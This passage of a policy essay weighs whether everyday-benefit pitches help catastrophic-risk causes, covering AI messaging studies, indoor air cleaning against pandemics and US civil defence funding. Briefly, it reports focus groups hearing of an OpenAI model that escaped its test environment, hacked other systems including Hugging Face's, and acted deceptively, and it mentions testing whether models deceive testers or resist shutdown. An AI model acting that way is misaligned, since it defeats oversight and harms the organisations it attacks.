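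The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines had no consistent effect on ratings of present harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment it rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

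*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which goes further than its experiments support. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument, part of it is that political leaders fill their legislative proposals with future AI and that companies steer public discussion towards it. Experiments on people who read five headlines can't show what legislators or companies do.

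For co-benefit framing, the effect in the other direction matters more. An advocate who starts with biased hiring software hopes that listeners will come to worry about loss of control as well. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about present harms, so their data could show whether this made people more worried about catastrophe, but their article reports only the effects of the extinction headlines. They also measured support for a petition in the first experiment and for AI policies in the second. The article doesn't report those results either, so the largest set of experiments on AI messages adds little evidence about which message wins votes for a law.

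### The climate precedent

Climate researchers have studied co-benefits for longer, and their results depend on whether they measured people's beliefs or the effect of a message. In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2016), Paul Bain and colleagues surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries about the kind of society that tackling climate change would produce. People who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more moral and caring community, were more willing to act on climate change in public, in private and with their money. This link was about as strong as the link between willingness to act and believing that climate change is important, and it was similar for people who doubted that climate change was real.

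Progress and a caring community were the two kinds of benefit that stood out. Less pollution and disease, the benefits closest to those of a school purifier, were not among them. The study is also a survey, so cause and effect could be reversed. People who already support climate action may be more inclined to expect benefits from it.

In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath report two survey experiments with 1,675 participants in total. They compared the usual justification for cutting emissions, reducing the risks of climate change, with others such as new technology and green jobs, stronger communities or better health. They concluded that changing the justification was unlikely to raise public support. Unlike the American ranking of AI messages, their experiments measured support for policy.

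Both studies can be right, because a belief that climate policy brings progress may matter a great deal even if a single paragraph can't create it. If so, Kaufman's plan has an advantage over a leaflet, since people who live with clean air for years may come to value it without anyone arguing for it. These findings are a less certain guide to AI laws. By 2016 most people had heard about climate change for years and had settled opinions, whereas many people's opinions about AI are still forming, so a new frame may have more effect. Researchers have also tried to make climate change feel closer, for instance by describing local damage, but the results are highly inconsistent, so making a danger seem immediate may not win support.

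### Whether people can take in extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction are not merely unpopular but work against human psychology. In their account, people dismiss reminders of death to protect themselves, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with" such warnings. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI, and infer them from research on other subjects.

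Their own counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, weakens their claim about fear of death. The film, about nuclear war, changed attitudes to nuclear weapons. They attribute this to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembering the Second World War. But nuclear war reminds people of death at least as strongly as AI does, so if fear of death were the main obstacle, the film should have failed. Their explanation suggests that people lack an example of the danger, and AI provided one in 2026.

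Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups reacted to a script about AI. The messaging firm held the groups in late July and in August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to future catastrophes and ended with six proposals for regulation.

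In the first round, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by quoting AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the quotations fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the warning of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

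The firm had expected that talking about present harms would earn enough trust for listeners to take catastrophe seriously. In the first round that wasn't enough, and the message worked only after the firm added a real example of an AI system out of control. The firm also changed other lines between rounds, including one that openly compared AI risk to Hollywood science fiction, so the example may not be the only reason for the improvement. There was no control group, and the summary doesn't give the number of participants, so the result is a useful lead but not firm evidence.

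Opinion polls also suggest that people can grasp the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and describe that share as steady. The essay on extinction, citing Seismic, reports that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Different poll questions may explain this large discrepancy, but even the lower figure is more than a third of the public.

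By 2026 many Americans wanted strict rules on AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, of whom 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems and 56% were more concerned than excited about AI's growth. The institute campaigns for regulation and wrote the questions. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, most of whom preferred safety rules even if America lost its lead over China as a result.

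People who choose to hear the argument at length can raise their estimate of the risk substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March. The median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% after the talk. However, an audience that starts at 50% is very unlike the general public, and there was no comparison talk about jobs.

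None of this contradicts the finding that extinction ranks last as a reason to act. Agreeing with a pollster that AI needs an off switch takes almost no effort, while writing to a legislator takes an evening that the same person could spend campaigning about a school closure or a hospital. The evidence fits the view that people can understand the danger but don't put it first. This matters to advocates, who can raise the priority of a danger that people already accept but could do little if people were unable to think about it.

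The two rankings may also be out of date. Researchers collected the American answers in October 2025 and the British ones in March 2026, before the Hugging Face incident became widely known and before Anthropic's researchers spoke out in September. Jobs and children might still rank first in new tests, but their lead over extinction could easily have changed.

### Whether the support carries over

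Even if the everyday message brings in more people, an advocate mainly concerned about catastrophe still needs some of them to support measures that do little for jobs, children or sick days. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this step depends on what campaigners and legislators do next. They hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicides will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, all of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. They also warn that such a campaign could stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving a regulator wider powers.

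The essay on extinction cites a British case as evidence that laws can grow. The death of a girl, Molly Russell, which a coroner linked partly to harmful online content, led to the Online Safety Act. Ministers have since added offences to the Act, and the government extended it to AI chatbots after people used Elon Musk's Grok to make fake intimate images. So far these extensions have covered more harms to people who use the internet or appear on it. A regulator with experience of chatbots is some help to an advocate who fears losing control of AI, but the Act's growth doesn't show that voters who wanted it would also want limits on AI training.

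Engagious's focus groups come closest to observing the step. Participants in the first round supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, and a kill switch for companies to use in a crisis, which has almost no everyday use. If that result held in a proper experiment, advocates would need to convince far fewer people about extinction than they think. But everyone had heard the whole script, including the part about catastrophe, so the focus groups can't show how much support the everyday part would have won alone.

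In the AI Policy Institute poll, fewer voters supported a ban when the alternative included mandatory safeguards or standards. A data centre with no AI-specific rules was one that 57% wanted to ban from their area, but 38% wanted to ban one with mandatory safeguards. Voters also preferred a ban on more powerful AI systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. A campaign on jobs or children that wins moderate standards could therefore leave MIRI's proposed halt with less support than before. Soares would not welcome that outcome, though people who think good standards would be enough will.

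Which message is better depends on how much of the support it wins carries over to the measure the advocate cares about most. For example, an advocate might send 10,000 leaflets about extinction and recruit 100 people, 80 of whom would back a limit on AI training. If the same number of leaflets about jobs recruits 400 people, the jobs leaflet does better only if more than 20% of them would back the limit. At 10%, it produces a mailing list four times as long but half as many supporters of the limit. The rankings from America and Britain bear only on how many people a message recruits, and only in relative terms.

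An experiment could estimate the second number. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about jobs, extinction, both or neither, then ask them to sign two petitions, one for a measure with everyday benefits and one for a measure that would help only in a catastrophe. A second request a month later would show whether the support lasted. The group that reads both messages matters because García Martínez and Carel, unlike many campaigners, put the catastrophe and the ordinary benefits in the same pitch.

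All the experiments on messages here concern AI or climate. For clean air, the carry-over problem arises only after a school board has agreed to the clean-air measures, when an advocate who has talked only about sick days asks the board to pay for a reserve of protective suits.

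## Do measures bought for ordinary days also work in the worst case?

A school that wants better attendance and an advocate who fears a pandemic can agree to buy an air purifier and still disagree on how much air it should clean. A modest improvement in indoor air might stop seasonal flu, which spreads weakly, but a virus as contagious as measles would keep spreading even in buildings with far better air than schools have today. Clean air is the best example because researchers have quantified both purposes.

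### Counting air changes

Engineers rate ventilation in air changes per hour. At one change per hour, enough outdoor air enters each hour to fill the room once. Filters and ultraviolet lamps bring in no outdoor air, so engineers rate them in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). A lamp rated at 5 eACH reduces the live virus in a room as fast as five outdoor air changes per hour would.

If the air in a room mixes fully, one air change removes about 63% of the virus, because the clean air mixes with the dirty air and the purifier filters some of it again. For example, if a purifier handles a tenth of the room's air every six minutes and the air mixes fully in between, each round removes a tenth of the remaining virus. After ten rounds, which make up one air change, 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, remains. As the steps get smaller, the remainder approaches 1/e, about 37%. Two air changes remove 86%, and five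 remove more than 99%.

That describes a room after the infected person has left. While the person is still there, the virus concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the number of air changes, so raising a room from 1.5 changes an hour to 6 cuts the virus in its air to a quarter.

Most buildings could be much better ventilated. Founders Pledge's *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light and Disease Transmission Reduction*, a 2023 investigation for donors, cites an estimate that American buildings typically get 1 to 2 air changes an hour. In one set of measurements, homes in several states averaged between 0.37 and 1.1. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least 5, and operating theatres need about 20 during surgery.

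In 2023 two non-profits, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, estimated how much each method could achieve. Upper-room ultraviolet lamps shine above people's heads, because their light harms skin and eyes, and clean the air as it rises. Far-UVC lamps can shine on the whole room.

| Method | Highest rate (air changes or eACH) | Rough yearly cost of each air change |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 6 | $135 |
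| Filters | 12 | $110 |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | 24 to 100 | $14 |
| Far-UVC | 322 | $15 to $46 |

The ultraviolet ratings are the least certain. A filter catches particles whatever germ they carry, but light inactivates some germs much faster than others. A reader commenting on the later second edition, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks revised*, said that many of the high ratings came from tests on coronaviruses, which are unusually easy to inactivate. Poliovirus and rotavirus need four to five times the dose, so a lamp that provides 100 eACH against a coronavirus might provide only 20 to 25 against them. The reader had not compared influenza, which matters more for pandemics. The reader also estimated that upper-room lamps cost nearer $100 per air change, which would remove most of their price advantage over filters.

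### How far transmission has to fall

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1. A measure that cuts transmission by a share *c* lowers R to R × (1 − *c*), so the outbreak stops growing when *c* reaches 1 − 1/R. The required cut is about 23% for seasonal flu with an R of 1.3, 60% for a disease with an R of 2.5, and 93% for measles with an R of 15.

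In the first edition of their report, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimated that mass deployment of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would cut transmission by 68%. They assumed that 95% of transmission happens indoors, that 80% of indoor transmission happens in public places such as schools, offices and restaurants, and that the best available equipment would cut transmission there by 90%. Multiplying the three gives 68%. After experts reviewed the work, they replaced this figure with a range of 30% to 75% and a median of 52.5%. The new range assumes ideal adoption in every public building in the United States, at a cost of $120 billion to $420 billion.

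| Virus | R | Cut needed | R after a 30% cut | After 52.5% | After 68% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 1.3 | 23% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Like early COVID-19 | 2.5 | 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Like measles | 15 | 93% | 10.5 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Any reduction in the estimated range would stop seasonal flu, but none would come close to stopping a virus like measles. Whether the reduction would stop a virus like early COVID-19 depends on which estimate is right. Under the original assumptions, 24% of transmission happens outdoors or in private homes, so even perfectly clean air in every public building would cut transmission by only 76%, which can't stop a virus with an R above about 4.2.

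Air cleaning that fails to stop a virus can still help. Once it has lowered R from 15 to 4.8, masks and other measures have to cut the remaining transmission by 79% instead of 93% to stop the spread. It also slows the outbreak, so that cases take almost nine rounds of infection to multiply a millionfold instead of about five. If each round takes a week, a government gains nearly four weeks to distribute masks or start making a vaccine.

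These calculations assume equipment everywhere. *Blueprint final report* describes simulations in which far-UVC lamps cover only part of the floor space in schools, workplaces and leisure venues, and none in homes. With lamps that cut transmission by 80% where installed, covering a randomly chosen tenth of the space reduced yearly infections from a flu-like virus already in circulation by 8.8%. Against a new virus with an R of 2.5, the same coverage reduced the number of people infected during the epidemic by 2.1% and its peak by 6.8%. Putting the lamps in the riskiest tenth of the space instead reduced the peak by 11.1%.

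In the simulations, lamps in at least the riskiest 60% of the space prevented the flu-like epidemic. The more contagious virus caused an epidemic every time, even with 80% of the space covered, although the peak fell by up to about 60%. So Kaufman's tentative target of 10% of rooms would give little direct protection against a new coronavirus, and the case for peacetime deployment has to depend on the factories, installers and public familiarity that come with it.

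Some older models give more hopeful results. In one, five extra air changes an hour in all of Hong Kong's public buildings cut smallpox infections by about 97% in a scenario with medium transmission. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, which collected these models, warn that many aren't backed by real-world data and that the results don't transfer well to a catastrophic outbreak.

### Where an everyday buyer stops

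An employer who buys clean air to save on sick leave will stop when the next improvement costs more than it saves. Suppose an office has 1.5 air changes an hour, and airborne illnesses cost the employer $1,000 a year. Suppose also that those illnesses fall in proportion to the amount of virus in the air, and that each extra air change an hour costs an estimated $110 a year with filters.

The first extra air change takes the office to 2.5 an hour and saves $400 a year. The second saves $171. The third would save only $95, less than it costs, so the employer stops at 3.5 air changes an hour, which leaves 57% less virus in the air than before. The 68% estimate assumes a 90% cut, which would take 15 air changes an hour. Going from 3.5 to 15 would cost the employer another $1,265 a year and save $329.

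If every public building cut the transmission inside it by only 57%, total transmission would fall by about 43%. That would leave a virus like early COVID-19 with an R of 1.4 and one like measles with an R of 8.5.

Cheaper equipment closes much of this gap. At $14 per air change, the low estimate for upper-room lamps, the same employer would go up to 10.5 air changes an hour and cut the live virus in the air by 86%. If everyone did this, total transmission would fall by about 65%, enough to stop the COVID-like virus, though the measles-like one would still have an R of 5.2. An advocate who wants protection against the worst case may therefore achieve more by paying for cheaper lamps than by convincing employers that a pandemic is coming.

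Many buyers would stop buying sooner than this employer, because other people receive most of the savings. According to the Brown University Pandemic Center, each school day a pupil misses because of flu costs society about $116, including childcare, parents' lost work and healthcare. A school that counts only its own budget will ignore those three costs and buy less clean air than would benefit its town, even in years without a pandemic.

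The assumption that infections fall in proportion to the virus in the air also overstates protection against the worst viruses. In the Wells-Riley equation, the usual model of infection in a room, a person who inhales one quantum of virus has a 63% chance of infection. If equipment cuts the dose by 90%, the chance of infection for someone who would have inhaled a tenth of a quantum of an ordinary virus falls from about 10% to 1%. Someone who would have inhaled ten quanta of a very contagious virus, and was almost certain to catch it, still has a 63% chance. The equipment would prevent about nine in ten infections in the first case but fewer than four in ten in the second.

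A milder version of this shows up in estimates for classrooms. Raising the airflow in one classroom from 1.34 to 5 air changes an hour would cut the virus in the air by about 73%, but researchers calculated that it would only halve the chance of infection. The 68% estimate is therefore probably too high for the most contagious viruses.

### Trials against ordinary illness

Cleaning the air can prevent infection. In a 1961 experiment, a Johns Hopkins team sent air from a tuberculosis ward to two groups of guinea pigs, after treating one group's supply with ultraviolet light. Only the animals that breathed untreated air became infected. It is less clear how much ordinary equipment reduces infection in ordinary buildings, where people also infect each other by touch and at close range.

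Results from schools are mixed, as the Milan and Nebraska trials showed. CIDRAP's *HEPA purifiers not tied to less viral exposure in elementary classrooms* reports on 200 classrooms in the north-eastern United States that took part in an asthma trial. HEPA purifiers, which use very fine filters, slightly reduced the variety of respiratory viruses but did not reduce pupils' exposure to them.

Observational studies are more encouraging. Erriu, Hasselgard-Rowe and colleagues (2026), in *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, reviewed 62 studies and found that schools with mechanical ventilation, especially with good filters, tended to have fewer infections or absences. Opening windows had less consistent effects. Schools with modern ventilation may differ in other ways, such as having newer buildings and richer parents, so this evidence is weaker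 than evidence from a trial. *Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students* compares rediscovered records from a single preschool before and after it installed upper-room ultraviolet lamps, and finds that respiratory absences fell.

The most discouraging result comes from care homes. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 91 English homes to use portable HEPA filters or continue as usual for a winter. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and shared rooms averaged 0.99 respiratory infections, against 1.04 in the other homes. The data are compatible with anything from 36% fewer infections to 33% more, so a useful benefit, such as a 25% reduction, is still possible. Staff sick leave didn't clearly change either.

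Unplugged machines can't explain the result this time, because the typical bedroom filter ran on 97% of days. But it ran on its quietest setting and cleaned 60 cubic metres of air an hour, or about 1.7 equivalent air changes an hour (eACH) in a 15-square-metre bedroom with a 2.4-metre ceiling. The researchers chose the settings with the manufacturer and members of the public to limit noise and draughts, and they doubt that residents would have accepted anything stronger. The trial therefore tested about as much air cleaning as these residents would tolerate in everyday use, which is well below what would be needed against a severe virus.

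The researchers didn't measure air quality, so they can't tell whether the air stayed dirty or residents infected each other in other ways. If the air stayed dirty, the same filters would also do little against a pandemic virus, and a stronger machine might work against both colds and the pandemic virus. If the filters cleaned the air but most residents caught their colds by touch, they could still help against a virus that spreads mainly through the air.

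The everyday argument for portable air filters has failed in care homes. In the University of Bristol article *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, researcher Ruth Kipping recommends that managers and local authorities not buy the filters to reduce infections, which could save £30 million a year, according to the article. An advocate who had persuaded a care home to buy filters by promising fewer infections would now struggle to persuade it to keep them, even if the advocate mainly wanted them there for a pandemic. Kipping adds that other settings, other age groups and stronger filters that people accept would need their own research.

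*Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* reports a smaller trial, in which 135 residents spent time with and without a bedroom purifier. The share who caught a respiratory infection was 25% with the purifier and 34% without it. This difference is larger, but it could still be due to chance.

Ultraviolet light has not done much better so far. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in four South Australian care homes. The researchers installed lamps in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms and switched them on and off in different zones over 110 weeks. Infections were 9% lower with the lamps on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers later added an analysis of the trend over the whole period, which showed a statistically significant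 12.2% reduction. Both reductions are far smaller than the 90% that 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities assumed for public places, although residents also spent time in bedrooms without lamps.

A French trial should give a clearer answer because nobody in the homes can tell whether the lamps are working. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes how researchers installed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, with hidden filters blocking the ultraviolet light in half of the homes at a time. The two groups of homes swapped after the first winter, and the second period was due to end in April 2026.

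Differences in how much virus people release may explain some of the disappointing results. Emory University's *New research led by Emory reveals major person-to-person differences in release* (2026) reports that when researchers infected volunteers with flu, the amount of live virus they breathed out varied enormously. A purifier that works well enough for an average patient may do little in a room with someone who releases far more, and a few such people could start most of the outbreaks recorded in a trial.

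### Far-UVC in 2026

Far-UVC could in principle clean air fastest, so it matters most for the worst viruses, but it has the least evidence from real buildings. In Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), Blueprint Biosecurity said that researchers still had to establish the doses needed in practice and finish working out the light's biological and chemical effects before running large randomised trials.

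The large effect found in a first comparison of care homes with and without far-UVC lamps is probably an overestimate. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, studied 12 Danish homes over six months. After adjusting for age, the home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88% fewer infections needing hospital treatment than the ten homes without lamps. The home with lamps in its bedrooms as well had only 31% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

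If the lamps had caused the difference, the home with more of them should have had the best result, but a home with fewer lamps did. That home cleaned its common rooms daily, while the one with more lamps cleaned them weekly, and the researchers didn't assign the homes at random. The infections also included urinary tract infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. The paper lists UV Medico, which makes the lamps, as an affiliation. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

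The cleaning rates are also uncertain. In one study, far-UVC at up to 2.7 microwatts per square centimetre gave between 35 and 184 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) against airborne bacteria. In another, 0.82 microwatts per square centimetre gave 1,480 eACH against a virus. A hospital can't work out from either result how many infections the lamps would prevent.

Blueprint Biosecurity is funding some of the missing research through its EXHALE award programme. According to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025), Blueprint chose teams to help assess the lamps for schools, hospitals and public spaces, and expected initial results in mid-2026.

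The safety evidence is stronger, though incomplete. An American body that sets workplace exposure limits used to allow 23 millijoules of this light per square centimetre over eight hours. *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* reports that the body has raised the limit to 160 for eyes and 479 for skin. The Danish lamps stayed within the old limit, so future installations could be several times brighter. But *Evaluation of ultraviolet irradiation at 254 nm and 222 nm* cites experiments on live human skin samples in which doses of around 500 caused minor DNA damage. The new skin limit is only slightly below that dose, although the much lower eye limit may be the one that restricts most rooms.

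The lamps also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs. Good filters on the lamps keep the amount very low, under 10 parts per billion in real rooms. *Effects of Germicidal Far-UVC on Ozone and Particulate Matter* (2025) describes tests of commercial lamps in an office conference room, covering both ozone and the fine particles that form when it reacts with other chemicals in the air. Schools often buy purifiers to remove fine particles, so the everyday case for lamps that add even a few is weaker than the case for purifiers.

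Far-UVC lamps work better on some germs than on others. *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens*, a 2026 review, concludes that low doses can inactivate respiratory viruses with a fatty outer envelope, such as influenza and coronaviruses. Bacterial spores need much higher doses, so a building that relied on the lamps alone would be less protected against them.

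Founders Pledge advises donors to support germicidal light in general, not just far-UVC. It argues that rushing far-UVC lamps into buildings to save a little time could turn the public against every kind of germicidal light, possibly for a very long time. Pushing everyday sales ahead of the safety evidence creates this risk directly, because a scare in schools could also leave hospitals without the lamps in a pandemic.

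Better sensors might let the same equipment serve both ordinary days and the worst case. The New York Times' *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) describes sensors being developed to detect traces of biological material in the air, such as the dust mite protein that causes asthma. A building with reliable sensors could run its fans quietly on most days and turn them up when the sensors detected a dangerous virus. Its owner would still have to pay for fans and filters big enough for the higher setting.

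### Other measures, from the most overlap to the least

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* makes the strongest claim for everyday equipment, arguing that simple, cheap countermeasures such as protective equipment, air filters and ultraviolet light could remove the vast majority of existential biological risk if people deployed them everywhere. Everyday demand can help make such products cheap, but it won't put them everywhere, and how far it falls short depends on the measure. For measures other than clean air, the ranking that follows is a judgement based on what ordinary buyers need.

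Cyber-defence for hospitals and utilities probably has the most overlap between everyday and worst-case protection. A hospital that fears ransomware, in which criminals lock its computers and demand payment, will keep backups, update its software and limit who can log in. Those precautions also make it harder for a hostile government or an AI system to break in. But ransomware criminals have a reason to leave the hospital able to recover, while an attacker who wants to cause lasting damage does not. A buyer concerned only with everyday threats would leave out spare parts for destroyed machinery, practice at running for weeks without computers, and plans for an attack on hundreds of hospitals at once, when outside specialists can't help them all.

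Buyers who want clean air for ordinary days leave out capacity, such as the 11.5 extra air changes an hour that the employer wouldn't pay for.

Monitoring for seasonal flu and monitoring for new viruses can share samples more easily than tests. A health department that wants to predict the flu season can collect sewage and run a PCR test, which looks for known genetic sequences. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but it misses a new virus whose sequences don't match. Metagenomic sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material present and can reveal an unfamiliar virus, but it needs many more readings to find a rare one. If a new virus makes up one in 100 million fragments in the sewage, a laboratory that reads 10 million fragments will probably miss it, while one that reads a billion can expect to see it about ten times. A department that only wants flu forecasts would leave out the sequencing,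 but it would still pay for the collectors, laboratories and staff that sequencing depends on.

More spending on biodefence doesn't guarantee anyone will fill this gap. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* estimates that American biodefence spending grew from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, but describes work aimed at the most catastrophic pandemics as especially neglected.

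Protective masks work in a pandemic just as they do on a building site, but everyday buyers need very few of them. A water utility might buy masks for the handful of employees who handle dangerous chemicals, but in a severe pandemic it would need to protect everyone who keeps the water running. If that is 400 people who each use one disposable mask a day, they would use 72,000 masks in six months. With reusable respirators, which have a rubber face piece and replaceable filters, the utility would need only 400 face pieces plus filters. It has no everyday reason to buy either kind for staff who don't work with chemicals, or to check that the masks fit them.

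Independent testing of AI models has less overlap, because everyday harms and catastrophes call for different tests. A school system wants to know whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, and an employer wants to know whether hiring software rejects women unfairly. They have little reason to pay for tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, deceive its testers or resist being switched off. Their tests would also leave out models that a company uses only internally, which could cause a catastrophe before any customer saw them. The inspectors' experience and legal powers would carry over, but the powers would be far more useful against catastrophe if they also covered unreleased models.

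Almost nobody would pay for DNA-order screening for its everyday benefits. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is asking. The university laboratory that placed the order gains nothing from this and would rather have its DNA quickly and cheaply. A company may screen to protect its reputation, but price competition encourages it to do the minimum, and anyone planning an attack can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Advocates therefore have to argue for screening by naming the danger. It can still be good value, since checking an order costs far less than refitting a building.

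Refuges, which Shulman and Thornley class as pure longtermist goods, have the least overlap between everyday and worst-case needs. A city might build a bunker as an emergency command centre, with beds and food to keep officials working through a few weeks of flooding. A city buying for that purpose would leave out years of supplies, a way to grow food, strict isolation from infected people outside, and a group with the skills to rebuild, all of which a refuge would need in the worst case.

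## Where the money went in programmes with two purposes

A school or hospital that buys protection for everyday use leaves out some of what the worst case requires, so someone has to keep paying for the rest. American governments have run several programmes meant to protect people both day to day and in a catastrophe, and a very rich foundation began another in 2026. Their spending is the best evidence of whether such programmes keep funding protection against catastrophe.

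### What would count as drift

The obvious sign of drift is a falling share of money for work that only the risk of catastrophe justifies. This work includes measures with no everyday use, such as refuges, and the parts of measures serving both purposes that an everyday buyer would leave out, such as a purifier's extra air changes or the sequencing of sewage for unknown viruses.

A broad pitch can fund more worst-case work than a narrow one even if the share spent on that work falls. Suppose an advocate who talks only about pandemics could raise $10 million a year and would spend all of it on worst-case work. A colleague who also promises fewer sick days raises $60 million and spends 30% of it, or $18 million, on the same work. If the share falls to 20%, that work gets $12 million, which is still more than the narrow pitch would raise. At 10% it gets $6 million, which is less. The break-even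 share is $10 million ÷ $60 million, or about 17%.

A fair comparison sets the money raised by a two-purpose pitch against what the threat alone would have raised in the same year, because money for protection is easier to find just after an attack than ten years later. Nobody can observe what the threat alone would have raised, but two rough substitutes are what the programme received before it took on a second purpose and what similar programmes raised by naming the danger.

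The reason for the change also matters. If a government spends less on bomb shelters because its enemy has collapsed, it is correcting its budget rather than drifting from its mission.

### Civil defence

American civil defence began under the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 with one purpose, to protect civilians from a Soviet attack. Its funding peaked during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Congress approved President Kennedy's request for a little over $200 million extra, mostly for fallout shelters, bringing the year's total to roughly $250 million. Kennedy asked for nearly $700 million the following year and got a little over $110 million. By the early 1970s the programme received about $80 million a year, around a fifth of the 1961 level after inflation.

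In 1972 the Nixon administration adopted a policy it called dual use. Local governments could use the staff and equipment that Washington helped pay for to prepare for floods, tornadoes and hurricanes as well as nuclear war. Sirens for missile attacks also warned of tornadoes. Federal grants covered up to half the cost of local emergency offices, whose staff spent much of their time on storms because storms came every year.

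Most of the fall in funding for nuclear preparedness came before this policy, so mission drift was not the main cause. Officials had stopped stocking fallout shelters before 1972, and by the mid-1970s much of the food in them had gone rancid. The nuclear threat alone no longer attracted much funding, so the second purpose probably kept some local offices from closing.

Congress tried to protect the original purpose. In 1976 it amended the Act to recognise that civil defence organisations could help after natural disasters without harming their main objective. In 1981 it let states spend civil defence money on natural disasters, but only if the spending was consistent with preparing for an attack, contributed to those preparations and did not detract from them.

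That condition is hard to apply. A county official who plans flood evacuations learns something about evacuating people before a missile strike, so almost any flood planning contributes to attack preparedness. If the same official never trains people to measure radiation, no auditor can identify which money went to floods instead. A fixed minimum, such as a quarter of each grant for work that only an attack would justify, would have been much easier to check.

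President Reagan then argued for civil defence on the threat of nuclear war alone. In 1982 his administration proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years, or about $600 million a year, largely on plans to evacuate cities during a crisis. Fear of nuclear war was high, yet Congress provided less than $200 million a year. Cities including Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to take part in the planning, partly because many residents thought nobody could survive such a war by driving to the countryside. Warning of a catastrophe raises little money if people don't believe the proposed measure would work.

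In 1993 Cox Newspapers reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had run civil defence since 1979, had spent far more on keeping the government working after a nuclear war than on preparing for natural disasters. Most members of Congress knew little about this spending. A secret programme designed only for a catastrophe had therefore kept its funding for more than a decade through classified budgets, while the public programme shifted towards preparing for storms. The secret programme mainly protected officials, who were well placed to defend its funding.

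Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994 and moved its remaining provisions into the disaster relief law, where they covered all hazards. The Soviet Union had collapsed and FEMA had recently performed badly after Hurricane Andrew, and both were good reasons to end the special status of nuclear attack. But the change left no separate fund for nuclear preparedness that a later government could enlarge if the danger returned.

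The attacks of September 2001 pushed the money the other way. FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for emergency services that year went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Hurricane Katrina struck the next month and killed more than 1,300 people. The failures in New Orleans had many causes, including weak levees and confusion over who was in charge, so the grants explain at most part of them.

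A 2007 law on these grants reversed the arrangement of 1981. States could use the money in ways that also prepared them for other disasters, if this helped build abilities they would need against terrorism. This time Congress also required states to spend at least 25% of the main grants on police work to prevent terrorism. Advocates for a worst-case purpose could seek a similar minimum, though it would protect only the activity it covers. Police work against terrorism already has plenty of everyday support, unlike the search for unknown viruses.

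Civil defence spending followed whichever danger had frightened people most recently: the Soviet Union in 1961, hurricanes in the early 1990s and terrorism after 2001. It did not shift steadily towards the everyday purpose. If that pattern holds for engineered pandemics or AI, advocates have more to fear from a long period without a scare than from a second purpose.

### Biodefence after 2001

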